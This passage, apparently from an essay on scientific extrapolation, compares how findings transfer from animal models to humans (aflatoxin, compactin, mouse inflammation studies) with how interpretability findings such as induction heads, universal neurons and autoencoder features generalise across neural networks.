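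Simple induction can also fail where the populations seem alike. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave young children extra food and taught their mothers about nutrition. Severe malnutrition among children aged 6 to 24 months fell by at least a third. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Children's bodies presumably use food the same way in both places, but in Bangladesh the extra food often went to other family members. The project also taught mothers about nutrition, but men did the shopping and a mother-in-law often ran the household.

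An obvious remedy, checking that the target has the same mechanism as the source, can make the study of the source redundant. Suppose that in population A, X causes Y by way of Z. To confirm this in population B, a researcher could establish that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y. But as Khosrowi (2019) points out in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, the researcher would then know from B alone that X causes Y in B. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Extrapolation is worth doing only when there is a limit to what we can learn about the target directly, yet justifying it seems to require the knowledge we lack.

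Any solution has to meet two demands, which *Models and mechanisms* sets out for research on animals. It has to explain how extrapolation can work even though the two systems differ in ways that affect the result, and how someone with limited information about the target can tell that the source is suitable. The second demand would be easier to meet if most differences were harmless. Reiss (2017) suggests that a difference matters if it concerns something the causal relation depends on. For example, differences between two species' digestive systems matter to whether a poison for one is a poison for the other, while differences in fur colour presumably don't. This test helps only if researchers can work out what the relation depends on without a complete study of the target.

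### Comparing the stages that matter

Steel proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers learn the whole mechanism in the source and then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ significantly. The reasoning for aflatoxin B1, the most common aflatoxin, went roughly as follows.

1. *Trace the mechanism in animals.* A first phase of metabolism converts the aflatoxin into another compound, and a second phase can make that compound harmless. In rats, some of it escapes and binds to DNA in liver cells wherever the base guanine occurs. The resulting structures are called DNA adducts. Cells that contain them have unusually many mutations in which a guanine–cytosine pair gives way to an adenine–thymine pair. Researchers found these mutations in cancer-promoting genes of exposed rats but not of unexposed ones.
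2. *Decide where the species are likely to differ.* Metabolism was the main suspect, since whether a compound causes cancer often depends on how the body processes it.
3. *Compare those stages.* The first phase was similar in mice, rats and humans, and was actually faster in mice. The second phase was extremely effective at removing the poison in mice, but not in rats or humans.
4. *Compare a later stage.* The compound caused the same type of mutation in human cells grown in a dish as it did in living rats.

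Steel concludes that rats were a better model for humans than mice. A researcher who compared only the first phase could not have explained why mice are safe, and might even have expected them to be at greater risk than rats.

The later stage is especially informative. Khosrowi draws the mechanism as a chain,

$$C \rightarrow X \rightarrow A \rightarrow Z \rightarrow B \rightarrow E \rightarrow Y,$$

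where $C$ is exposure to aflatoxin, $Y$ is cancer and the other letters are stages in between. Suppose that $E$ is a bottleneck, which means that exposure can affect cancer only by affecting $E$. A researcher then changes the exposure of some human cells and finds that $E$ changes as it does in rats. Humans may still differ from rats at $X$, $A$, $Z$ or $B$, but no such difference has stopped the effect from reaching $E$. If $E$ does not change, something earlier in the chain must have blocked the effect, even if nobody knows where. One measurement can therefore replace four.

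This works only if $E$ is a bottleneck in the target as well as the source, and if the last step, from $E$ to cancer, is alike in both. The measurement at $E$ supports neither assumption. For the last step, researchers have to rely on something else, such as the phylogenetic inference described earlier or the fact that the same mutation appears in cells as different as those of bacteria and humans. Steel's method therefore still uses simple induction, but only at a stage where there is less reason to expect a difference.

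Steel also proves a theorem about when such an inference is valid. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that researchers must know that the factor promotes the outcome in the source, and that it does not also work against the outcome there by another route. They can then infer that it promotes the outcome in the target, provided that at least some members of the target have the mechanism and nothing blocks it in them. In the aflatoxin case, they can conclude that aflatoxin raises the risk of cancer among humans, but not by how much.

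Researchers sometimes use results in animals to estimate how large an effect is in humans. Exposed humans had substantially more DNA adducts than exposed rats, which suggested that the effect in rats might be a lower bound for the effect in humans. Trott notes that in comparisons like this, a difference between cells in a dish and cells in a living animal can look like a difference between species. A comparison with rat cells in a dish would help to distinguish the two.

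The condition about opposing routes is easy to overlook. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the case of compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, which Akira Endo and his collaborators isolated in 1972. Compactin blocks an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol, and it did this very efficiently in cultures of mammalian cells. But when they gave it to rats, the rats' blood cholesterol hardly changed. Endo's company nearly abandoned the drug, but he kept studying it and found that rats respond by making more of the enzyme, which cancels the drug's effect. Philosophers call this masking. Compactin did work in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now a standard treatment for people. The drug's target was much the same in the cell cultures and in the rats, so comparing them at that stage alone would have given the wrong answer about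 rats.

### Objections to process tracing

Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (1995) that an animal can support a causal conclusion about people only if the two have no causally relevant differences. They expected such differences nearly everywhere, because evolution changes whole organisms whose parts depend on one another. They accepted that animal studies can suggest hypotheses about people but doubted that such studies can establish them.

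LaFollette and Shanks's standard is too strict for many claims. Whether a difference between species matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Humans and rats form different numbers of adducts, which rules out copying a dose from one to the other, but this is not evidence against the claim that aflatoxin is dangerous to both. LaFollette and Shanks have a stronger case about precise predictions, because almost any difference in metabolism can change a number.

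Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, offer another reply, based on results from several species. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes benzo[a]pyrene, a compound in coal tar and tobacco smoke, as carcinogenic to humans, although studies of cancer in humans were not enough to establish this. The compound causes tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks. These animals differ from one another as well as from humans, so a peculiarity of one species is unlikely to explain all eight results.

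Researchers also had evidence about the stages in between. Mice convert benzo[a]pyrene into a compound that binds to DNA, forming adducts that researchers linked to a particular mutation in lung tumours. People exposed to benzo[a]pyrene convert it into the same compound, and researchers measured one of the adducts in chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers. They also found similar mutations in the lung tumours of non-smokers who had breathed coal smoke.

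Results in eight species do not rule out a protective mechanism unique to humans, just as success in many other animals would not have revealed how rats cancel the effect of compactin. The measurements in exposed workers make such a mechanism less likely, at least for the stages up to adduct formation. The agency again concludes only that the compound is a hazard, which leaves the size of the risk open.

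Howick and colleagues raise four problems for any extrapolation that relies on mechanisms, including Steel's. Researchers often understand the mechanisms incompletely. Researchers also usually study mechanisms under laboratory conditions that may not apply elsewhere. Mechanisms can behave paradoxically, as when drugs for epilepsy cause seizures. Finally, they think Steel's account remains circular, because it requires researchers to already know what they are trying to infer about the target case.

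Their main example of incomplete understanding is a group of drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Patients who have many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In a randomized trial, 4.5 per cent of patients given one of two such drugs died of a disturbed heart rhythm or cardiac arrest within about ten months, compared with 1.2 per cent of those given a placebo. The drugs had set off another mechanism that nobody had suspected. Howick and colleagues ask how a researcher who believes that some stage is a bottleneck can be sure that the treatment doesn't affect the outcome by a route that bypasses it.

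*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* replies that the objection confuses two inferences. One predicts an effect from knowledge of a mechanism alone, as the heart doctors did. The other starts with an effect that experiments have already shown in the source, and uses mechanisms only to judge whether it will also occur in the target. Nobody had shown in any population that the heart drugs reduced deaths, whereas experimenters had seen aflatoxin cause tumours in rats. This answers only part of the objection, because an unknown mechanism in the target can still cancel or reverse an effect that is well established in the source. The paper accepts that this danger is greater for claims about a whole organism than for claims about how a drug affects a single component.

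The charge of circularity is more specific. To show that the first phase of metabolism is alike in rats and humans, Steel cites a study that included humans. Howick and colleagues argue that such a study makes the one on rats redundant. They say the same of the second phase and of every other stage at which someone compares the two species. According to Khosrowi, Reiss (2010), reviewing *Across the Boundaries*, also questioned whether the aflatoxin research had avoided this circularity.

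This seems to overlook what the human studies left out. Howick and colleagues point out that one of these studies used only blood samples in the laboratory and did not measure any effect on patients' health. A study of how blood or liver cells process aflatoxin cannot by itself show that people who eat it will get cancer. The link between the early stages and tumours came from experiments on rats, so those experiments still provided some of the evidence. They would have been redundant only if the human studies had covered that link too.

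But if we need the rats because nobody has observed the last step in humans, this reply leaves the inference dependent on a step that nobody has checked. Steel can say that there are good general reasons to expect damaged DNA to cause tumours in both species, and this seems right. A critic also seems right to answer that those reasons, and not the comparison of stages, support the last part of the argument.

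Howick and colleagues accept that knowing a mechanism sometimes helps. Aspirin benefits patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan can show which kind a patient has had. Knowing a mechanism can also give reason not to extrapolate. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and doctors already knew that frail old people have weaker livers, so they had reason to suspect the danger in advance.

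Khosrowi objects that the target may not yet contain what needs to be compared. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some already had cancer, so the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. He calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, nobody in the target has yet received the treatment. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them up properly, and officials want to know whether nets would do the same in another region, where people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, no survey can show what proportion of nets people hang up. Distributing some to find out would be an experiment on the target, which extrapolation was supposed to replace.

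He also suggests that researchers can test some stages separately, for example by checking that the insecticide kills mosquitoes caught in the new region. They can also ask people there what they would do with a free net. The answers may be unreliable, but they are evidence about the target that researchers can use without assuming the conclusion.

Russo raises a different problem, which affects interpretability more than toxicology. Different mechanisms can produce the same effects, so even a successful inference that X promotes Y in the target does not establish how X does so. A health agency may not need to know the mechanism to keep aflatoxin out of food, but a researcher who wants to say that a large network contains a certain circuit does need to know it, because the circuit is the mechanism.

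Francesco Guala suggests in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010) that extrapolation may also be possible without process tracing. He and Steel both discuss the sale of broadcasting licences by the US Federal Communications Commission. Economists tested several sets of auction rules in the laboratory, and in 1994 the commission used the chosen rules in a real auction, which went as expected. The commission could decide how its auction would work, so it could make the target resemble the source. Developers of neural networks can likewise build a new network to the design of one that researchers understand, although they cannot directly choose which circuits training will produce.

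### One set of data and two verdicts on the mouse

Comparing stages also requires a standard for how similar two responses have to be. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2013), Junhee Seok and colleagues measured gene activity in the blood of patients with severe burns or injuries and of volunteers given a bacterial toxin, and compared it with gene activity in mice under similar stresses. They selected the genes that changed most in the patients and checked how the corresponding mouse genes had changed. Burns and injuries had very similar effects on these genes in humans. Between humans and mice, however, the squared correlation $R^2$ was only 0.0 to 0.1, and the mouse genes changed in the same direction as the human genes about as often as chance would predict.

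Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalysed the same datasets in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015). They found correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, and 77 to 93 per cent of the genes they compared changed in the same direction in both species. Three choices account for much of the difference between the two analyses.

| Choice | Seok and colleagues | Takao and Miyakawa |
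|---|---|---|
| Which genes to compare | Those that changed in humans, whatever they did in mice | Those that changed in both species |
| Smallest change that counts | Twofold | 1.2-fold |
| Measure of agreement | Squared correlation | Rank correlation, not squared |

The last choice makes the results look further apart than they are. An $R^2$ of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, and squaring 0.43 and 0.68 gives 0.18 and 0.46. The two kinds of correlation are not quite interchangeable, but on either scale the gap is smaller than the one between 0.1 and 0.68.

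The choice of genes matters more. In an invented example, 1,000 genes change in humans and 400 in mice. Of these, 200 genes change in both species, 170 of them in the same direction. The other 800 genes that change in humans barely change in mice, where their small random fluctuations go up half the time and down half the time.

| Genes selected | Number | Same direction in the other species |
|---|---|---|
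| Changed in humans | 1,000 | 170 + 400 = 570 (57%) |
| Changed in both | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Changed in mice | 400 | 170 with a clear change (43%) |

Both figures are correct, although someone could cite the first row to argue that mice are nearly useless and the second to argue that they are excellent. Takao and Miyakawa found a real similarity, because even among genes selected for changing in both species, unrelated changes would match only half the time. However, their method leaves out every gene that responds in humans but not in mice, and those genes are a large part of what worries critics of mouse research.

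Neither selection quite fits an inference from mice to humans, because both teams used the human results to choose their genes, and a researcher extrapolating from mice does not have those results yet. That researcher has seen a gene change in a mouse and wants to know how likely it is to change in the same way in a patient, which the third row shows. The studies also compared patterns of gene activity rather than responses to treatment, so even perfect agreement would not show that a drug that helps mice will help people.

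Researchers who compare networks have to make similar choices. If they look only at attention heads that score highly in both networks, they will leave out every head that only one network has. They can avoid arguing about the selection afterwards by choosing components in the source network alone and then looking for each one in the target.

### Adjusting for known differences

Sometimes researchers know how two populations differ and can correct for it. The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl worked out when this is possible. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common certain groups are, and the answer is the transport formula

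$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The symbol $do(x)$ means that an experimenter sets $x$ rather than just observing it. $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ is the probability of the outcome $y$ in group $z$ of the source population when the experimenter sets $x$. $P^*(z)$ is the proportion of the target population in group $z$. The formula weights the effect in each group of the source population by that group's share of the target population.

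For example, suppose that a researcher switches off an induction head and measures how often the network predicts the next token correctly. Accuracy falls by 40 percentage points on prompts that contain a repeated sequence and by 5 points on others. On a set of texts in which 80 per cent of prompts contain repetition, the average loss is

$$0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 5 = 33 \text{ points}.$$

If only 20 per cent contain repetition, it is

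$$0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 5 = 12 \text{ points}.$$

A researcher who reported only the first average would make the head seem nearly three times as important as it is on the second set of texts. With the formula, the researcher can predict the second average without repeating the ablation, by counting how many texts in the second set contain repetition.

The prediction depends on each group showing the same effect in the source and the target. This can fail even within one network if the groups are too coarse. For example, the loss of 40 points might be an average over equal numbers of prompts that repeat a passage exactly, with a loss of 60, and prompts that repeat it loosely, with a loss of 20. If all the repetition in the second set of texts is loose, the true loss there is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points, not 12. The researcher can fix this by dividing the prompts into finer groups.

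Dividing the prompts into groups cannot fix the problem when it arises between two networks. Suppose a second network has a spare head that takes over part of the main head's job, so that switching off the main head lowers the score by 15 points on prompts with repetition and by 5 on others.

| Prompts with repetition | Loss in the first network | Loss in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33 | 13 |
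| 20% | 12 | 7 |

A researcher who studied the first network and used the formula to predict the second would be wrong in both rows. The formula holds only if the loss on each kind of prompt is equal in the two networks, and the researcher does not know whether it is.

Khosrowi makes the same criticism of economists who extrapolate by reweighting. He distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ. They can have different proportions of some group, a factor can have a stronger influence in one than in the other, or a causal link can be missing from one of them. Extra lessons might help pupils in one school system and harm them in another where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Reweighting corrects only for differences at the first level, which for networks correspond to differences in the prompts. Two networks differ at the second level if a head matters more in one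 than in the other, and at the third if one of them has no such head.

A related formula covers the case in which researchers can observe an intermediate stage in the target. If the whole effect of $x$ passes through $z$, nothing else influences both $z$ and $y$, and the step from $z$ to $y$ is the same in both populations, then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(x)).$$

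Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 per cent of exposed rats with many DNA adducts get tumours, as do 10 per cent of those with few. If 70 per cent of exposed humans have many adducts and the rest have few, the predicted tumour rate for exposed humans is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38 per cent. This calculation makes Steel's reasoning about bottlenecks quantitative, but it requires a given level of adducts to be equally harmful in both species, whereas his reasoning required only that adducts be harmful in both.

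### From an open network to a larger one

Researchers can try the same approach on a network they can examine only in part, as with many commercial models. Suppose they have full access to a small open network and want to know whether a much larger one also uses the two-head circuit to continue repeated text. They can send prompts to the larger network and read the probability of each next token, but they cannot switch anything off inside it.

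1. *Trace the mechanism in the open network.* The researchers locate the head that leaves the trace and the induction head that uses it, and confirm each stage by ablation.
2. *Decide where the larger network is likely to differ.* Trott followed heads that attend to the previous token through the training of the Pythia models, which have between 14 and 410 million parameters. In the larger ones, this kind of attention appeared earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak. That is some reason to think the first stage doesn't fade with size, though 410 million parameters is small for a language model today. Later stages are more of a worry, because a larger network has more layers that could cancel what an induction head adds, and more heads that could do its job.
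3. *Compare what can be measured from outside.* The researchers send the larger network random tokens in which A is followed by B, and later A occurs again. They record the probability of B, then replace the first A with some other token and record it again. A fall shows that the network was using the earlier pair.
4. *Look for a stage in between.* If the developer is willing to release the attention weights for chosen prompts, the researchers can check whether any heads attend to the token that followed last time, and whether heads in earlier layers attend to the previous token.

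In the third step, the researchers experiment on the target itself by changing the input and observing the output. This shows that repetition affects the output, but not how. A network that found the earlier A and then moved one position forward would respond the same way. A match at the output also gives much less information about the mechanism than the mutations did in human cells, because the output is the end of the chain rather than a bottleneck within it.

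This gap can be hard to notice from a network's outputs alone. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) cites earlier work on small models which suggests that a network's mechanisms can change abruptly during training while its behaviour stays the same.

The fourth step gets closer, and it is easier to apply to a transformer than to a liver. Toxicologists had to discover which stages a poison must pass through, and Howick and colleagues doubt that anyone can be sure of having found them all. A transformer's design guarantees that an earlier token can affect a later position only through attention, though possibly by way of positions in between. If researchers found from the weights that no head at any layer attends to the previous token, the two-head circuit as described could not be at work. If they found both sorts of head, the circuit would be a good explanation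 of the behaviour in the third step, but they would still be relying on the small network for the claim that these heads do the copying.

Training records can provide a little more evidence. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) studied networks that saw a small part of their training text many times over. The repetition damaged their ability to copy and their induction heads more than their general performance. The paper presents this result as a link between events inside a network and trends in its loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text. Developers can publish a loss curve without giving anyone access to the network. But the paper identifies only one other such link, in the work of Olsson and colleagues, so in 2022 there was little evidence of how reliably a pattern in the loss reveals a particular component.

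None of these steps would show what happens if someone switched the heads off in the larger network. Other heads might take over, much as the rats' livers made more of the enzyme that compactin blocked. The researchers could look for this kind of compensation in a series of open networks of increasing size. If the damage from ablation shrinks steadily as the networks grow, they should expect it to be smaller still in the closed one. If the developer agreed to run the ablation, the result would replace this chain of inference, as Howick and colleagues would predict, but the developer would still need the work on the small network to know which of the thousands of heads to switch off.

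## Testing the claim across many networks

When researchers can inspect the internals of the networks they want to generalize to, they can look for a component in each network and count how often they find it, instead of inferring that it is there.

### What a count can show

Suppose a team draws nine networks at random from some population and finds an induction head in all nine. If only half the population had such heads, nine in a row would turn up about twice in a thousand tries. If 72 per cent had them, it would happen about one time in twenty. By the usual convention, the team rejects any frequency that would produce its result less often than that, so it can claim that at least 72 per cent of the population has induction heads. When a fraction $p$ of the population has the component, the chance of finding it in all $n$ networks is $p^n$, and the lowest frequency the team cannot reject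 is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Networks examined | Lowest frequency if all have it | Lowest frequency if all but one have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
| 9 | 72% | 57% |
| 34 | 92% | 87% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

If one of nine networks is an exception, the team can claim little more than the 55 per cent that five successes in a row would support. This calculation uses only the count. A team with independent grounds for thinking the population is uniform can claim more, as Mill's chemist could from one sample.

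A team can generalise only to the population it sampled. Nine seeds of one recipe are a fair sample of the networks that the recipe can produce, but they are no evidence about what another text, design or training objective would produce. Trott examined nine seeds in each of four sizes of Pythia, which makes 36 networks, and 36 successes would put the lower limit at 92 per cent. For a claim about training recipes, though, he had at most four cases, and four successes would put the limit at only 47 per cent. Those four were not a random sample either, since they belong to one family and learned from the same text. Testing sixty mice of one strain has the same problem. Developers build networks that serve their research or business, so, as Trott says, the networks that exist are not a fair sample of those that could exist. Sampling more widely therefore helps only up to a point.

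### Seeds of one recipe

A new seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to a training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) therefore started with seeds in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, to get a rough limit on how much similarity to expect after larger changes. A component that doesn't recur when only the seed changes is unlikely to recur when the design and the data change too.

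Trott's experiment of 2025 was about heads that attend to the token just before the current one, which is what the first head in the induction circuit does. He gave his 36 networks ten English stories of about a thousand words each, at 16 points in their training. For each head $h$ and each sentence of $n$ tokens he computed

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head gives, at token $i$, to the token before.

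Whatever the seed, the strongest head's score tended to climb steeply at around a thousand training steps, when the network had read about two billion tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 networks accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. Over training, the scores of two networks of the same size but different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of two networks of different sizes at 0.95. The shared timing is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, climb and level off will correlate strongly. However, the timing can only be shown to match to within a factor of about two, because Pythia's developers published the early checkpoints at doubling intervals.

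The heads were much less regular in where they formed. In the smallest models they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and the layer varied even more between sizes. Someone studying a new seed of Pythia therefore knows roughly when in training to look for a previous-token head but has to search several layers to find it. Trott measured only what the heads attend to and did not switch any of them off, so the experiment does not show what the networks use them for.

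*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of a small language model by mapping each one as it trains. All four maps had the same overall shape, including a projection the paper calls the spacing fin. While the fin was developing, a group of tokens broke away from the main body of the map in two of the seeds but not in the other two. The paper examines only the first seed closely and doesn't identify the cause of the difference. It also acknowledges some tension between wanting seeds to look alike and wanting a method that can detect real differences. A map coarse enough to make every seed look the same would miss the exceptions that the count in the table depends on.

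### Single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues asked whether individual neurons recur across networks. They ran 100 million tokens through each of ten networks, five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, and recorded the neurons' activity.

1. For each neuron in the first network, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most closely.
2. They repeated this after randomly mixing together the neurons in each layer of the other networks. This gave the correlation to expect if individual neurons were nothing special.
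3. They subtracted the second figure from the first, averaged over the four other networks, and called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5.

In the medium size, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent in the small size. A neuron with a close match in one seed usually had one in all the others. Most of the universal neurons also had a recognizable function. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and one makes the network less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050, which is usually a year.

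More than 95 per cent of the neurons had no counterpart by this test. The networks may still compute the same things, because two networks could represent all the same concepts but divide them among their neurons differently.

The percentage also depends on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose one. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed up on the small GPT-2 model with a similar measure and tried three thresholds. Three quarters of the way through training, 2.4 per cent of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.6, 5.7 per cent at 0.5 and 11.3 per cent at 0.4. The choice of threshold can therefore change the figure nearly fivefold on the same data, enough for a researcher to present networks as alike or not.

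The follow-up also tracked the neurons during training. With the threshold at 0.5, the universal share grew from 4.7 per cent a quarter of the way through training to the 5.7 per cent just mentioned. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next, and in the last two layers, more than 90 per cent did. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. But their first checkpoint was at 100,000 steps, a hundred times later than when Trott's heads appeared, so the study can't show when most of the neurons formed.

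### Features and the tool that finds them

Features may be a better unit to compare across networks than neurons. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Michael Lan and others, who used sparse autoencoders to extract features from several language models and found that the features were significantly similar across models. But an autoencoder is also a trained network, so the features it extracts may depend on its own random seed.

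In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. Of about 131,000 features extracted from one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent appeared under both seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models. An older type of autoencoder produced more consistent features across seeds than the newer type that many researchers had come to prefer.

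This result involved only one network, so it is not evidence for or against universality. But it does affect how to interpret comparisons between networks. Suppose a team trains one autoencoder on each of two networks and finds that 27 per cent of the features match. That figure can't be interpreted without knowing how closely two autoencoders trained on the same network match. If two autoencoders trained on the first network match on only 30 per cent of their features, the two networks are nearly as alike as the method could ever show. If those autoencoders match on 90 per cent, the networks are different by this measure.

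Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the network uses. This supports Williams and colleagues' doubt that there is a single true decomposition, though a better autoencoder might still be more stable.

### Sizes and training time

Until about 2024, most circuit studies described one network at the end of its training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of the circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

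The networks acquired these abilities, and the types of head behind them, after training on similar numbers of tokens, regardless of their size. During training, one head could stop doing a job and another could take it over, but the circuit still carried out the same procedure. Larger networks also tended to have larger circuits.

This result helps in deciding how much detail to put in a claim. "Head 4 of layer 3 copies the name" could become false of the network where it was found after a little more training, while "Some head copies the name that appeared only once" would still be true and would have a fair chance of holding for a network forty times the size. Trott's experiment a year later examined a much simpler component, but it used nine seeds at every size, which made it possible to distinguish a difference between sizes from an accident of one training run. Both studies used Pythia,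 and neither shows what happens in another developer's networks.

### Other architectures and developers

In *Towards Universality* (2024), Junxuan Wang and colleagues moved further from the source case by comparing a transformer with Mamba, a state-space network that has no attention heads. Mamba reads a text in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary, called the state, which it updates at each token. Wang and colleagues extracted features from both networks with sparse autoencoders and found that most features in one had a similar feature in the other.

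They then traced how Mamba continues repeated text and found a circuit structured like the induction circuit, but Mamba writes information about a token into its state one position late. In the earlier example, it writes information about "cat" when it reaches "sat", so it doesn't need a separate head to record it there. An explanation that mentions attention heads therefore fails for Mamba, but one that says only that some component links "cat" with the position of "sat" seems to cover both circuits. This explanation, at the second of the four levels of detail described earlier, applies more widely and still describes the mechanism.

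Wilam's 2026 study instead compares two code-writing models from different developers. With only two networks, the formula would put the lower limit at 22 per cent even if they had agreed on everything. Some of the agreement is still informative because the networks could easily have differed. For instance, both had two to three times as much specific circuitry for concepts in Rust as for those in Python.

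Two networks are enough to refute a universal claim. Wilam cites a study that located code syntax in the early layers of a single model. DeepSeek fits that description, but Qwen does not. If this difference holds up under a better measure, the claim that "language models process code syntax in their early layers" wrongly generalized from one network.

The largest of these surveys, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), compared 162 networks that process images. These included 99 convolutional networks, which are an older design for images, and 51 transformers.

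1. They showed each network the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 types of object, and recorded how similarly it represented every pair in its second-to-last layer.
2. They broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. A dimension gives every photograph a weight, so one dimension might be high for animals and another for red things.
3. For every pair of networks, they matched the dimensions one to one. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

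The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. The team also compared each network with itself, a check that Paulo and Belrose's result suggests is needed. Two analyses of the same network typically scored 0.84, so the most universal dimension, at 0.54, reached 64 per cent of the highest score the method could be expected to give.

Untrained networks were a further control, since any two networks of that sort might represent photographs alike even with random parameters. The untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale, as did raw pixels and random noise, so most of the similarity must come from training.

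Mahner and colleagues then looked for what makes a network's dimensions universal. They found no significant effect of architecture among 64 networks trained on the same images. Size, accuracy and training on a larger collection of images didn't matter either. They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. I would put less weight on the architecture result than they do, because one of the four types of architecture had only six members and another had only three, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one that explains 29 per cent of the variation.

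Some differences between recipes clearly mattered. A group of 25 networks shared one design and one set of images, but each learned a different visual task. They all scored low, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole survey. Within the group, networks that learned to name objects or scenes scored higher than the rest. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while others of the same design trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. The universal dimensions are therefore universal among networks that mostly learned to handle photographs of everyday things. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards tasks people find useful.

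They also asked people to label a sample of the dimensions by looking at the photographs with the highest weights. The raters could make no sense of 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Gurnee and colleagues had found something similar with neurons. If this pattern is general, it biases the published record, because researchers publish explanations of the components they can make sense of, and those are the ones most likely to recur. A high rate of recurrence among published components would then be a poor guide to how often the rest of a network's components recur.

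### Shared parts and shared work

A component can appear in nearly every network without mattering much in any of them. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's table of similarities. The loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01), so the dimensions peculiar to one network affected how it arranged the photographs as much as the shared ones did.

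Nandan and colleagues report nearly the opposite for neurons. Setting the output of all the universal neurons to zero changed the network's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the others changed them very little. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, which gives some reason to expect a difference. But the others make up about 95 per cent of the neurons in the network's MLPs, so the result, taken literally, means that GPT-2 small can do without nearly all of its MLP neurons. That would be surprising enough to need an independent check. The two studies measured importance differently, one by the arrangement of photographs and the other by the network's output, so they don't strictly conflict.

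Networks can share most of a representation and still behave differently. In 2022, Jones and colleagues studied image networks that had learned to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture meant to make a network misclassify it. They found that these networks had very similar representations of images and concluded that "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), using four measures of similarity and three sets of images.

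On the set that Jones and colleagues had used, more resistant networks again had more similar representations. On the two other sets, most of the measures showed no clear trend for ordinary images. The more resistant two networks were, the less often they put an ordinary image in the same class. Klabunde and colleagues traced this disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into an answer, and found that retraining this layer made the networks agree more. Similar representations were therefore not enough to infer that the networks would give the same answers.

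Tests of whether an attention head does a particular job are often too easy to pass. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a network work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In both the 14-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, they found heads whose attention to the word that settles the meaning, here "marinated" or "friendly", grew as the network got better at telling the meanings apart. One head in the small network gave that word 76 per cent of its attention on average. Switching such heads off made performance worse, especially in the small network.

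But in all those sentences, the deciding word came directly before the noun. A head that always attends to the previous token would pass the test without doing anything specific to ambiguity. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted a phrase such as "kind of" between the deciding word and the noun, and in another version they made the deciding word a verb instead of an adjective. The small network's heads performed poorly after these changes, while several heads in the larger network kept attending to the deciding word.

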